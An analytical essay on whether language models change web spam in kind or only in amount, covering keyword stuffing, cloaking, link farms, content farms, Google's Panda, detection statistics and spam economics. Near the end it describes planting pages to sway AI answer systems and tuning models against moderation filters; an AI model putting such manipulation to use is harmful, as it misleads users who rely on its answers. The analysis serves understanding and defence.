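# Do Language Models Make Web Spam Worse in Kind, or Only in Amount?

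## How did web spam work before language models, and what held it back?

Web spam consists of pages that people publish mainly to win search ranking, clicks or mentions, and that are of little use to readers. It has existed since the search engines of the 1990s. For most of that time, programs could produce millions of pages of rubbish, but spammers had to pay people to write text that a reader would take for an article. Since 2022, language models, which write fluent prose on request, have removed most of that cost, and people disagree about the consequences. Some think web spam can now do things it could not do before. Others think there was always far more spam than anyone could read, and that search ranking and personal recommendation still determine what people see.

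Both positions depend on an account of how web spam worked before language models. A machine-written page, meaning one whose text came mostly from a language model, is not necessarily spam, and before 2022 people or very crude programs produced nearly all spam.

### Search engines, and the money in a high rank

A search engine works in three stages, which Google calls crawling, indexing and serving. Automated programs called crawlers discover pages and download their text, images and videos. Indexing software then analyses the content, chooses a main version from any near-identical copies, and stores the result in a database called the index. When somebody types a query, the engine serves results by finding matching pages in the index and ranking them. Google does not accept payment for a place in that ranking.

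The order of search results matters commercially. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) cites a finding that about 80% of searchers look at no more than the first three batches of results, so most never see a page that ranks hundredth. Website owners therefore have a reason to practise search engine optimisation (SEO), which means shaping pages and links so that search engines rank them higher. Much of this is harmless. Clear titles and sensible structure help both search engines and readers, and search engines encourage them. SEO becomes a problem when it takes the place of content.

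A spammer can make money from a high-ranking page by putting advertisements or affiliate links on it. An affiliate link sends the reader to a shop with the page owner's code attached, and the shop pays the owner a commission on the click or the purchase. Owners of high-ranking pages also sell links to other sites, because search engines count links when they rank pages. Advertising and commissions bring in little per visitor, so the usual strategy was to publish many pages that each drew visitors from a few searches. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork) points out that search engines bear part of the cost, because spam enlarges the index and makes every query more expensive to answer.

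### Stuffed and cloaked pages

The earliest techniques manipulated the words on a page. Many search engines have used some form of a score called TF-IDF to judge whether a page is relevant to a query. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) gives the example of a page on which "ipod" accounts for 15 of the 30 words, so the word's term frequency (TF) is 15/30, or 0.5. The engine multiplies TF by a second number (IDF), which is larger the fewer pages contain the word, and adds up the products for all the words in the query. A spammer can raise a word's TF by repeating it, but cannot change how rare the word is across the web.

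Spammers therefore turned to keyword stuffing. Repeating a few terms raises a page's ranking for a few queries, while adding hundreds of unrelated terms makes it match many more, which works best for rare terms. Spammers stuffed page titles, web addresses and the hidden text descriptions of images. They also stuffed the "meta" tags that describe a page to machines, until search engines largely stopped using those tags.

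A page stuffed with keywords looks absurd to visitors, so spammers hid the extra words, for instance as white text on a white background. Cloaking goes further by showing crawlers a different page from the one visitors see. The spammer's server recognises crawlers by their network address or by the label that browsers and crawlers use to identify themselves. Google gives the example of a site that shows the search engine a page about travel destinations and visitors a page about discount drugs. Search engines penalised cloaking, but first they had to detect it. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* reviews several attempts, including a patent of Marc Najork's in which a toolbar in people's browsers would report a signature of the page they saw. The difficulty with this method is that many honest pages also change between visits.

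### Links, PageRank and link farms

The author of a page controls every word on it. Links from other people's pages are harder to control, and this is the idea behind PageRank, the first algorithm that Google used to order its results. It scores a page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more when it comes from a page that itself has a high score. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. In the simplified form that Farooq describes, the score of a page $p$ is

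$$r(p)=\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{|q|}$$

where the sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $|q|$ is the number of links on page $q$.

Although every score depends on other scores, one can compute them by starting with equal scores and applying the rule repeatedly until they stop changing. For example, in a web of three pages, page A might link to B and C, B to C, and C to A. In each round, A receives all of C's previous score, B receives half of A's, and C receives the other half of A's plus all of B's.

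| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Settled | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

A and B each have one incoming link, but A has twice B's score because its link comes from a strong page that links to nothing else.

Now suppose a spammer adds a page S that links to A. Nobody links to S, so its score is zero, however many keywords it contains. If the owner of A then sells the spammer a link to S, A's score splits three ways, and the new settled scores are 0.429 for A, 0.286 for C and 0.143 each for B and S. The purchase gives S the same score as B and lowers the scores of both B and C. This is why a market in links exists. It is also why Google's rules forbid buying or selling links for ranking purposes and ask sites to tag paid links so that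 they pass on no credit.

A spammer who does not want to buy links can build a link farm, a large set of pages that exist only to link to the page the spammer wants to promote. Under the simplified formula, farm pages that nobody links to would have no score to pass on. The full version of PageRank gives every page a small minimum score, because it assumes that a surfer sometimes jumps to a random page instead of following a link. With the usual setting, in which the surfer follows a link 85% of the time, a farm of 1,000 pages that each link only to the target gives it 851 times the score of a page with no incoming links. Spammers also added links in blog comments, swapped links with one another, and bought expired web addresses to inherit the links that still pointed there.

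So ranking pages by their links made spamming harder but didn't prevent it. A link farm has to be large to match one link from a page that many others already link to, and somebody has to set it up and keep it running.

### Copied text, and the statistics that caught it

Spammers needed text for all these pages, and the cheapest way to get it was to copy other people's. They scraped material from real pages and republished it, often stitching several sources together. Because search engines often penalise duplicates, spammers moved on to article spinning, which means rewording the copied text, typically with a program that swaps in synonyms.

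A search engine can find copies by cutting each page into short overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and comparing the sets. Two pages that share most of their shingles are near-duplicates. Fetterly and colleagues had already used clusters of near-duplicates to find spam. Spinning makes copies harder to detect this way because changing a single word changes every shingle that contains it.

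Ntoulas and colleagues instead looked for signs of spam in the text of individual pages. They randomly sampled 17,168 English pages from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and judged each by hand. They found 2,364 spam pages, or 13.8%. The true share was probably higher, since the crawler already excluded some spam. The share also varied widely by domain, and about 70% of .biz pages were spam.

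Some of the signs the researchers found are very simple. Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely to be spam than not. Every sampled page whose words averaged ten letters was spam, because spammers ran words together ("freemp3") to match searches that left out the space. To measure repetition, the researchers compressed each page with gzip, a common program that replaces the second copy of a passage with a short pointer to the first, so repetitive pages shrink more. A typical page shrank to about half its size. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam.

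Another test asked how ordinary the wording was. The researchers split each page into overlapping runs of, say, three words and looked up how common each run was across the whole collection. For a page with $k$ runs, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(\text{run}_i)$$

where $P$ is that run's share of all the runs in the collection. Stock phrases give a low score and unusual combinations a high one. Spam was over-represented at both ends. The low scorers probably kept repeating themselves, and the high scorers had words in an order that no speaker of English would use. Honest prose mostly sat in between.

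No single test was good enough to use alone. The best, compression, caught 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12.0% of all the judged pages. The researchers therefore fed all the measurements to a program that learns a flow chart of threshold tests from labelled examples. It built ten charts in turn, each giving more weight to the pages that earlier ones had got wrong, and the ten then voted on each page. The combination caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 honest pages, or 1.3%. If it had been the only defence, the pass rate, which is the share of spam pages that get past a filter and reach a place where people can see them, would have been about 14%.

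These results are impressive for a method that essentially counts words. The researchers would have preferred to check grammar and meaning, but that took too much computing in 2006, so they used statistics that usually correlate with both. The method depended on spammers being unable to produce prose with normal statistics at a price they would pay.

### Content farms and Panda

Some businesses did pay people to write original text. A content farm publishes many cheap articles, each aimed at a search query, to earn advertising or referral money. The best known was Demand Media, a Californian company that started in 2006 and ran the how-to site eHow. Its *Form 10-K* for 2011, the annual report that it filed with the American securities regulator, describes the process. Software analysed data on search queries and user behaviour to find topics that people wanted, advertisers would value and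 the company could cover cheaply enough. Freelancers checked and edited the proposed titles. Other freelancers claimed a title and wrote the article, then editors checked the copy and the facts, and a program checked for plagiarism. The resulting articles were neither copied nor stuffed with keywords, so text statistics of the kind that Ntoulas and colleagues used could do little to identify them.

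CNNMoney's *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reports that Demand Media produced 5,700 new items a day, on top of a stock of 2 million articles and 200,000 videos. The company had more than 10,000 freelancers, according to its share-offering documents, quoted in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, reported average pay of $15 to $20 a story. These figures suggest that writers' fees came to very roughly $100,000 a day, a large total despite the low pay per article, though the estimate is only indicative because some of the items were videos. Demand Media lost $22 million in 2009 and had never made a profit when it applied to sell shares in 2010.

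It is debatable whether all of this was spam. Mangalindan wrote that for every useful guide to a wedding shower, there was an odd one about how to put on a Speedo. Google could rank such sites lower without settling the question. Its blog post *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (24 February 2011) announced a change that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States. The change lowered the ranking of sites that added little for users or copied from other sites, and raised that of sites with original reporting, research and analysis. Google later called it Panda.

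The first release missed eHow, its most famous target. In *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, Weintraub (2011) reported figures from the analytics firm Sistrix showing that eHow's visibility score rose from 270 to 310 while competitors such as Mahalo fell. A second release, in April, used data on people's behaviour as well as page content. Google had recently offered a browser extension that let users block sites from their own results. The February release did not use data on these blocks, but Google later found that it had dealt with 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. In April, Google (2011) explained, the company began using the data in its rankings where it had high confidence, and extended the change to more obscure low-quality sites. The new signals affected about 2% of American queries. By August, Google had announced that it was extending the change to most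 other languages, where it visibly affected 6–9% of queries (*High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

This time eHow suffered. Demand Media's report dates the decline in eHow's traffic to the second quarter of 2011 and attributes it to Google's changes, which is plausible because the site got 54% of its page views from Google searches. Mangalindan cites the company's own figures of a 20% fall in search referrals and a 12% fall in eHow's page views. Freelancers told him that the number of assignments had dropped from tens of thousands a day to 500 and sometimes 150. The company's revenue kept rising for a while, but the audience did not come back. According to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*, eHow's American visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013.

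This episode is the best precedent for doubting that language models change much. Mass-produced text that was original and well formed had got past the text filters, and Google demoted it by judging whole sites and using evidence of what visitors wanted. However, Google needed two attempts to demote eHow, and a site that depended less on Google for its readers would have had less to lose.

When Google's automatic systems are not enough, its staff can also review a site and impose a manual action, which lowers the site's ranking or removes it from the results. Human review is slow, but one decision can cover a whole site.

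### How good were search results in 2022 and 2023?

A decade after Panda, many people complained that search had got worse, but the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested the claim in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024). They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They collected results first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October 2022 until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks by text alone, over a collection of the 200 million most popular web pages.

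Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% of those from Bing and 41% of those from DuckDuckGo. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract about a majority of search results. The figure was 18% for ChatNoir and 2.35% for the web collection as a whole. The whole collection is a poor baseline, because people who search for the best headphones want product reviews, and reviews often contain affiliate links. ChatNoir's figure was lower partly because it was worse at finding reviews. An affiliate page is also not necessarily spam, since careful testers earn commissions too. The researchers therefore classified the most frequent sites by hand. They judged 9% of those on Startpage to be outright spam and another 16% to be review farms that produce product lists with little effort. On Bing the shares were 23% and 15%.

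Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their wording was more repetitive. Reviews with affiliate links had the smallest variety of words for their length. But this variety also tends to fall as a page gets longer, and the higher-ranked pages were longer, so low variety is a weaker sign of poor quality than it first appears. The correlations with rank hold on average and could not predict where a particular page would rank.

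Over the year of the study, Google's ranking updates reduced spam only temporarily. Spam sites disappeared soon after an update, but affiliate pages gradually returned before the next one. The number of affiliate links in Google's results fell sharply after September 2022 and again, by less, after the updates of February and April 2023. The most link-heavy pages in Bing's results declined by almost 70% between February and August 2023, but the researchers could not determine why. They concluded that search engines and spammers were alternately gaining the advantage. Google's results were somewhat better on affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, although the variety of wording declined on all the engines.

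Most of this describes search before machine-written text was common. The separation is imperfect, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months after the first collection, and the researchers suspected, but did not test, that AI had already written some of the pages. But the spam was already there at the first collection, and Google's results had more of it then than later. Bad search results in 2025 or 2026 are therefore not proof by themselves that language models did the damage, since product search results were already poor.

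A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and it writes by picking one such word after another. Because it composes each sentence afresh, its pages seldom share long runs of words with existing ones. It also follows the patterns of ordinary prose, so it can fill a page without repeating itself or stringing words together at random. It can cheaply produce the kind of story that Demand Media bought for $15 to $20.

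## What would count as a difference in kind?

Both sides accept that language models make spam cheaper to write. They disagree about whether the cost of writing was what limited the damage. If it was, cheap text should bring a difference in kind, meaning a change in what gets past the filters, which defences work, whether an institution such as a forum can function, or how the harm comes about. If something else limited the damage, there will only be a difference in amount, meaning more of the same spam, which existing defences handle as before.

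### The argument for a change in kind

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, made the argument in early 2023 in a piece in Communications of the ACM. He began with a hoax in which a ring of fake websites claimed that the actress Mayim Bialek sold CBD gummies. Some of the sites were still online eleven months after she had publicly objected. They earned money from advertisements and linked to one another to inflate their search rankings. Marcus did not know whether a language model had written any of them, and he granted that content farms had long done such work by hand, but he expected the scale to change. With a model and very little labour, a spammer could produce whole networks of blogs and fake reviews that promote one another, and Marcus thought such networks might become the biggest threat Google had ever faced.

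This is mostly an old mechanism made cheaper. The links between the fake sites raise their rank, and better prose doesn't increase the score a link passes on. Better prose might still help the ring get past filters that detect link farms by their rubbish text, because the sites would look like ordinary blogs.

People who moderate forums and blog comments make a more precise argument. Spam used to be either easy to produce and easy to catch, like identical advertisements for Viagra, or hard to catch but laborious to produce, like a message researched and written for one victim. The laborious kind was profitable only against valuable targets. A language model removes this trade-off, since it can write a comment that mentions the flowers in a blogger's photograph and then links to an online game, and it can do this for thousands of blogs.

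On the web, spun pages are the cheap sort and content-farm articles, written by paid writers, are the expensive sort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter lets through one in 1,000 spun pages and one in ten content-farm articles. A spammer who can afford either a million spun pages or 10,000 content-farm articles gets about 1,000 pages through either way. If a model then writes a million pages as good as the content-farm articles, 100,000 get through, even though the filter judges both sorts of page as well as it did before.

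404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* argues from volume alone. An attacker can guess a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on until one works. 404 Media thinks people do much the same to social networks, where thousands of accounts, many posting several times a day, publish machine-made videos and images until the recommendation algorithm picks one up. One short video of a creature turning into a spider and then a giraffe had 362 million views. But one huge success is little evidence of how many attempts failed, and the examples are mostly videos rather than web pages. Unlike a PIN, a search engine's ranking can also change during the attack, once its engineers notice.

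### The argument for a change in amount

The best-known argument on the other side was originally about propaganda. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with researchers. They doubted that the leak would lead to the wave of disinformation many experts expected, because lies were already easy to produce and the hard part was getting people to see them.

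They developed the point in a longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). One of their examples is a fake, AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The picture spread because the hoaxer's Twitter account had a blue check mark that made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with large followings shared it. The essay makes a similar argument about phishing, in which a message tricks somebody into giving up passwords or card details. A model can vary the wording of every email, but mail filters also examine the sender and the link or attachment that the message has to carry. Their summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, describes the gain for propagandists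 as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) adds that people have limited attention. Misinformation was already abundant, most people saw very little of it, and a small group with particular traits, such as low trust in institutions, consumed most of it. More supply should therefore make little difference unless some people want misinformation and can't find it.

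Applying these arguments to commercial web spam is an inference, and only partly a safe one. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the leading sceptics about machine-written propaganda, wrote in 2023 that spam "might be similar", but they meant email scams. They relied on a paper claiming that scammers deliberately write implausible messages to find the most gullible people, and later added a note accepting that fieldwork on Nigerian scammers gave good reason not to rely on that paper. Their original post also lists search engine spam among the misuses of language models that were already happening, so they never claimed that web spam would stay as it was.

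The argument about demand also applies poorly to spam, because hardly anybody seeks out spam the way some people seek out conspiracy theories. People search for headphones or a way to fix a tap, and some will open whichever page is near the top, so spam can exploit demand that already exists. For obscure questions, it may have few good pages to compete with. Simon and colleagues also rely on misinformation being rare in most people's reading, whereas spam was already common in product searches by 2022. The point about limited attention does apply, because a page of search results has only about ten places.

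Some sceptics point to filters that don't depend on the text. Well-known people already get more messages from strangers than they can answer, so they reply mainly to people they know or people recommended to them. Members of small communities recognise one another. A website can also ask for proof of identity or a small payment, which is a small burden for one honest person but a large one for somebody with thousands of fake accounts. These defences suit conversations better than search. A search engine can favour established sites, but it can't exclude strangers entirely, because people use it to find pages by strangers.

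Voting is another possible filter. On a discussion site where readers vote comments up or down, bad machine-written comments should sink, and the good ones should bother nobody. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Language Generating AI Is a Free Speech Nightmare* describes an early case in which voting did not filter out machine-written text. A student at Berkeley used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, to write a blog that reached first place on Hacker News, where readers vote on links about technology. Other readers voted down the few who suspected that a machine had written it. This is a single case, and a blog that people chose to read and recommend is not obviously spam.

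Google holds that the origin of spam makes no difference. Landymore's *SEO Spammers Are Absolutely Thrilled Google Isn’t Cracking Down* reports that Danny Sullivan, who speaks for Google's search team, wrote in November 2022 that content made just to rank was the same problem whether 100 people, a spinning program or an AI wrote it. Three months later Google (2023) published similar guidance, which Sullivan wrote with his colleague Chris Nelson, according to Search Engine Land's *Google reiterates guidance on AI-generated content*. In the guidance, Google compares machine-written pages to the mass-produced human articles of about ten years earlier, which it had handled by improving its ranking rather than banning them, and says that AI gives content no "special gains". This describes Google's policy, which the company could hold sincerely even if its filters were failing.

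### Harm as a product of four factors

One can compare the two positions more exactly by splitting the harm into factors. Let $N$ be the number of spam pages, $p$ the pass rate, $r$ the average number of readers of each page that passes, and $h$ the average harm from one reading, such as wasted time or a bad purchase. Then

$$\text{harm}=N\times p\times r\times h$$

Language models raise $N$. If the other factors stayed the same, the harm would grow in proportion, so the sceptics need one of those factors to fall. Limited space in the search results could lower the pass rate. Suppose 10,000 spam pages compete for a query with ten results and two get in, a pass rate of 0.02%. If the number of spam pages rises to a million and spam still wins two places, the pass rate falls to 0.0002%, and people see as much spam as before.

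In this situation, a falling pass rate doesn't show that the filter has improved, and spam's share of the results is a better measure. Other places, such as inboxes, have no fixed number of slots. If a filter lets a constant share of spam into an inbox, ten times as much spam means ten times as many unwanted messages. That would be a significant difference, but one in amount.

### Can volume alone beat a ranking?

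More spam pages can win more places in search results, because spam pages are sometimes ranked too high by mistake and each extra page is another chance for that to happen. The argument from fixed slots overlooks this, since it assumes that spam wins the same number of places however many spam pages compete.

Suppose a search engine scores each page by its true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve, and all the spam pages for a query have the same low quality. About two-thirds of the spam pages will score within one standard deviation of the spam average, and only about one in 32,000 will score more than four standard deviations above it. If there are 1,000 spam pages with independent errors, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If there are a million, it will be about 4.9.

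Now suppose that a page needs a score of 4 to appear among the first ten results. A spammer with 1,000 pages has about a 3% chance of getting at least one of them there. A spammer with a million pages can expect about 32 to reach that score, which is more than enough to fill all ten places. The engine scores each page as accurately as before, and the pages are no better written. So volume alone can get spam into the top results, which gives some support to 404 Media's comparison with guessing a PIN.

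The gains shrink quickly. A thousand times as many pages raised the best score by only about 1.6 standard deviations, and the search engine could cancel that by making its random errors a third smaller. A spammer would also rarely aim a million pages at one query. If the pages were spread over 100,000 queries, each query would get ten. About 32 of the million would still pass if every query had the same threshold, but many of those would appear in searches that few people make.

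The assumption of independence matters more. Pages from one language model resemble one another in style and structure, and spammers often use the same instructions for all of them, so an engine that underrates one page will tend to underrate the others. If a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance is common to all the pages, the expected lead of the best page is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

| Spam pages | Best score, independent errors | Half the variance shared | Nine-tenths shared |
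|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

With nine-tenths of the variance shared, a million pages do no better on average than ten independent ones. Shared errors also make the results more erratic. With the bar at 4, no page would clear it in about 199 contests out of 200, but several thousand would in the remaining one. An engine that fails to recognize spam in one model's style might let through a great deal of it until somebody noticed. Spammers can also search for such weaknesses by varying the models and instructions they use, watching which pages rank, and making more like them. *Disinformation with LLMs* predicts that people will tune models against moderation filters in roughly this way.

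Judging whole sites weakens the effect of volume, because errors that raise and lower page scores on the same site largely cancel out. If the million independent pages sit on 1,000 sites of 1,000 pages each, and the engine ranks each site by its average, the best site scores only about 0.1 above the spam average. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from pooling when identifying sites whose text comes mostly from language models. They ran 30 trials on sites they had made themselves. In 90% of the trials, their classifier missed at most 15.2% of the machine-written sites when given one page from each, and at most 1.5% when given 15. They were looking for machine writing rather than spam, but pooling evidence can help detect either.

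Google pools evidence across a site's pages to some extent. Its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) says that Google ranks mainly by individual page but also uses some site-wide signals. Google has since said that it generally assumes a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the pages share, and a spammer can avoid being averaged by putting a few pages on each of many sites, although each site then needs its own address and links. A site's good reputation can also help bad pages rank higher. CNET, an established technology site, published machine-written explainers with serious mistakes, and Landymore found that they were often among Google's first results.

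### A higher pass rate

The simplest difference in kind would be a higher pass rate. Researchers would have to test machine-written spam and older kinds against the same filter at the same time, because extra competition lowers every page's pass rate. If the sceptics are right, machine-written spam should do no better than content-farm articles did, and little better than spun text once search engines have adjusted. Their opponents expect it to pass about as often as expensive spam while costing about as much as cheap spam.

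The claim of a change in kind would fail this test if machine-written spam multiplied but spam's share of the results people see stayed flat for a couple of years. The sceptics would be wrong if that share rose and stayed up despite repeated search engine updates. A brief rise would settle little, because search engines can take months to respond. A rise in the total number of machine-written pages would not settle the question, because many of them may be useful.

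### The loss of a class of filter signals

A filter can use a page's text, the links that point to it, the site's history, and visitors' behaviour. Language models threaten the text signals most directly, because they can write fluent pages without the repetition and odd word order that exposed older spam.

The sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan concede that people used to judge whether a text was authentic partly by its confident tone and correct grammar, and that this "no longer works". They think the other signals are enough. *Disinformation with LLMs* reaches the same conclusion for large companies such as Meta, which can also examine network addresses, accounts and behaviour, but predicts that platforms that judge content alone will do very badly. Its conclusion is also less confident for email, where anybody can run a server and a filter has less information besides the message.

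A change in Google's spam policy supports both sides. Until March 2024, the policy covered "automatically-generated content". Google then widened it to cover mass-produced pages regardless of who or what made them, partly because, it explained, it was no longer always possible to tell whether automation alone had produced a low-quality page. Sullivan would say that the principle stayed the same, but the new difficulty in telling how a page was made could count as a difference in kind.

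If there has been a change in kind, filters that read only the text should get worse at catching spam as models improve. That prediction would be wrong if such a filter could still separate machine-written spam from useful pages about as well as Ntoulas and colleagues separated older spam in 2006. A detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text would not be enough, because a shopkeeper may use a model to describe real goods. The failure of text filters would count against the sceptics only if more spam reached readers as a result. If other signals made up for the loss and readers saw no more spam than before, only the defences would have changed in kind.

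### An institution that stops working

Limited space protects readers only if no person has to do the sorting. At a small forum or a magazine, moderators or editors have to read what strangers send in. They are then the readers in the formula, and every submission takes up their time even if they reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned in March 2023 that machine-written submissions had overrun a question-and-answer site and a science fiction magazine. Kyle Kingsbury helps moderate a server of a few hundred people on the social network Mastodon, which began receiving plausible account applications from what he believed to be an automated campaign. He wrote in July 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, "I don’t know how to run a community forum in this future." He did not have time to screen the applicants, and each wrong rejection would shut out a real person.

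LessWrong, a discussion site where readers vote on posts, shows what adapting can involve. Its moderators were receiving more and more machine-written text, so they adopted a policy. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any. In March 2026 the moderators tightened the policy. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, including those by established members, unless the writer has put the machine-written parts in marked blocks. Much of this text is not spam, and the moderators' main reason for the rule is that readers want to know a person believes what a post says. Still, the moderators evidently found voting alone insufficient. The site has kept going, as the sceptics would expect, but it now has more rules and an automatic filter.

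The sceptics predict that most institutions will find such arrangements and continue to accept work from strangers. If a group of similar institutions had coped with spam before 2022 and then closed, or shut out newcomers, because of machine-written submissions, that would be evidence against the sceptics. A few closures would be weaker evidence, because forums and magazines have always failed for many reasons. If the submission queues returned to normal after a modest measure such as a small fee, the claim of a difference in kind would fail in this case.

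### Harm without a human reader

Simon and colleagues hold that information has no effect on the world until people see it. In the formula, a page with no readers likewise does no harm, apart from the storage and computing a search engine uses on it. Spammers target recommendation algorithms to reach viewers, so 404 Media's remark that machine-made content is aimed at algorithms rather than people is consistent with this view.

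AI answer systems, which are chatbots or search features that retrieve web pages and write one answer from them, may be an exception. People can read the answer without opening the pages behind it, so a page could influence what they buy without having any human visitors. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that publishes content to influence such answers, contrasts this with spam aimed at human readers and calls it "a path that needs no reader at all". A person still has to read the answer for it to do harm, but the page itself no longer has to attract or convince anyone, and without visitors, a filter that relies on their behaviour has no data to learn from.

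Google treats spam in AI-generated answers as a form of existing search spam. On 15 May 2026 it clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated responses in its search engine, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that this added no new rules. The existing rules are enough only if the old defences also protect AI answers, for instance because answer systems choose their sources from pages that already rank well. An experimenter could test this by inventing a product, praising it on pages that nobody visits and that rank poorly in ordinary search, and then asking several answer systems for recommendations in the same category. If they regularly recommended it, the sceptics' claim that spam can do nothing without readers would be false. If they did so only after the pages ranked well in ordinary search, spammers would still have to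 get past the old defences.

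## What does cheap writing change in the economics of spam?

A spam page is worth publishing if it earns more than it costs. Let $v$ be the number of visits the page gets over its life, $m$ the revenue per visit, $c_w$ the cost of writing the page, and $c_p$ its share of publishing costs such as web addresses, hosting and links. The page makes a profit if

$$v\times m>c_w+c_p$$

Suppose that advertising brings in $5 per thousand visits, or half a cent per visit, and that publishing costs nothing. An article that costs $15 to write then needs 3,000 visits to break even, while one that costs two cents needs four. A query that sends a page 50 visits brings in 25 cents, which is too little to justify paying a writer $15 but enough for a two-cent article to make a profit.

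The $5 is an assumption, but both writing costs are realistic. In CJR's *In Demand* (2010), the laid-off reporter Nicholas Spangler described a week of writing for Demand Media, where most of the about 270,000 titles he could choose from paid between $3 and $15. His first article took three hours and earned him $15. Pay at the bottom of the market seems to have changed little since. The consultant Lilach Bullock puts it at one to five cents a word in 2025, or $10 to $50 for a thousand words.

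AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A thousand-word article takes roughly 1,500 tokens, and the instructions might take another 500. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, so the article costs 1.6 cents. It costs less than a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, the company's cheapest model, and about six cents at the prices Willison lists for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most capable models. A model that reasons at length before it writes can cost several times more, because the customer also pays for the reasoning tokens.

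The price of machine-written text is still falling. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* set the price of an earlier Luna model at $1.20 per million tokens written, and the current one costs $0.50. But further cuts will hardly matter to spammers, since even free text would save them only two cents a page. Machine-written articles have made up about half of new articles since early 2025, according to figures from the SEO firm Graphite in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). This steady share suggests that the cost of writing was no longer the main limit by then, but the evidence is weak because many of these articles aren't spam and a steady share can hide a growing total.

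Cheap writing also makes it less important to choose topics well. Demand Media's chief executive found that topics chosen by its software earned 4.9 times as much as those chosen by editors, according to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010). When each article cost $15, it was valuable to forecast which topics would earn money. A spammer who pays two cents per article can skip the forecast, write about everything, and see which pages attract visitors.

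### The costs that a model does not remove

Cheap writing favours very large sites, because once an article costs two cents to write, publishing it can easily cost more, and a large site spreads that cost over more pages. He and Govindan looked at several AI tools that build whole websites and found paid plans of $20 to $120 per site. On a $120 site with 100 pages, each page's share is $1.20, so a two-cent article needs 244 visits to break even, rather than the four that would cover the writing alone. With 10,000 pages, the share falls to 1.2 cents and the article needs only seven visits.

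The sceptics' case rests on $c_p$. A search engine can make a page's rank depend on things that are still expensive or slow to get, such as links from established pages and a good record over several years. Social networks can favour old accounts and ban suspicious ones. If spammers need these things to attract visitors, cheaper text lowers only part of their costs. When a search engine removes a whole site, the spammer loses the money spent on its address and links as well as on the articles.

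Milder penalties, however, are now less effective. Demand Media projected that each dollar it spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008 would return $1.58, CJR reports. At that rate, a $15 article earns about $24, and losing 37% of that revenue eliminates the profit. If a two-cent article attracted the same visitors, it could lose more than 99.9% of them and still cover the cost of writing.

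After Google demoted its articles in 2011, Demand Media moved upmarket. Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost* reports that it offered a new group of feature writers up to $350 a story. From 2024, spammers who ran sites for advertising money instead used language models to publish more pages and make up for falling revenue, which they blamed on chatbots and the AI summaries in Google's results. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report this in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, based on a collection of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels.

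Forum members still did a lot of work by hand to keep their pages from being ranked as low quality. One wrote paragraphs and had ChatGPT expand them. Another recommended copying a directory of local doctors and having a model turn the entries into sentences, because Google would dismiss the raw data as thin content. Forum posts are imperfect evidence, since anyone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret.

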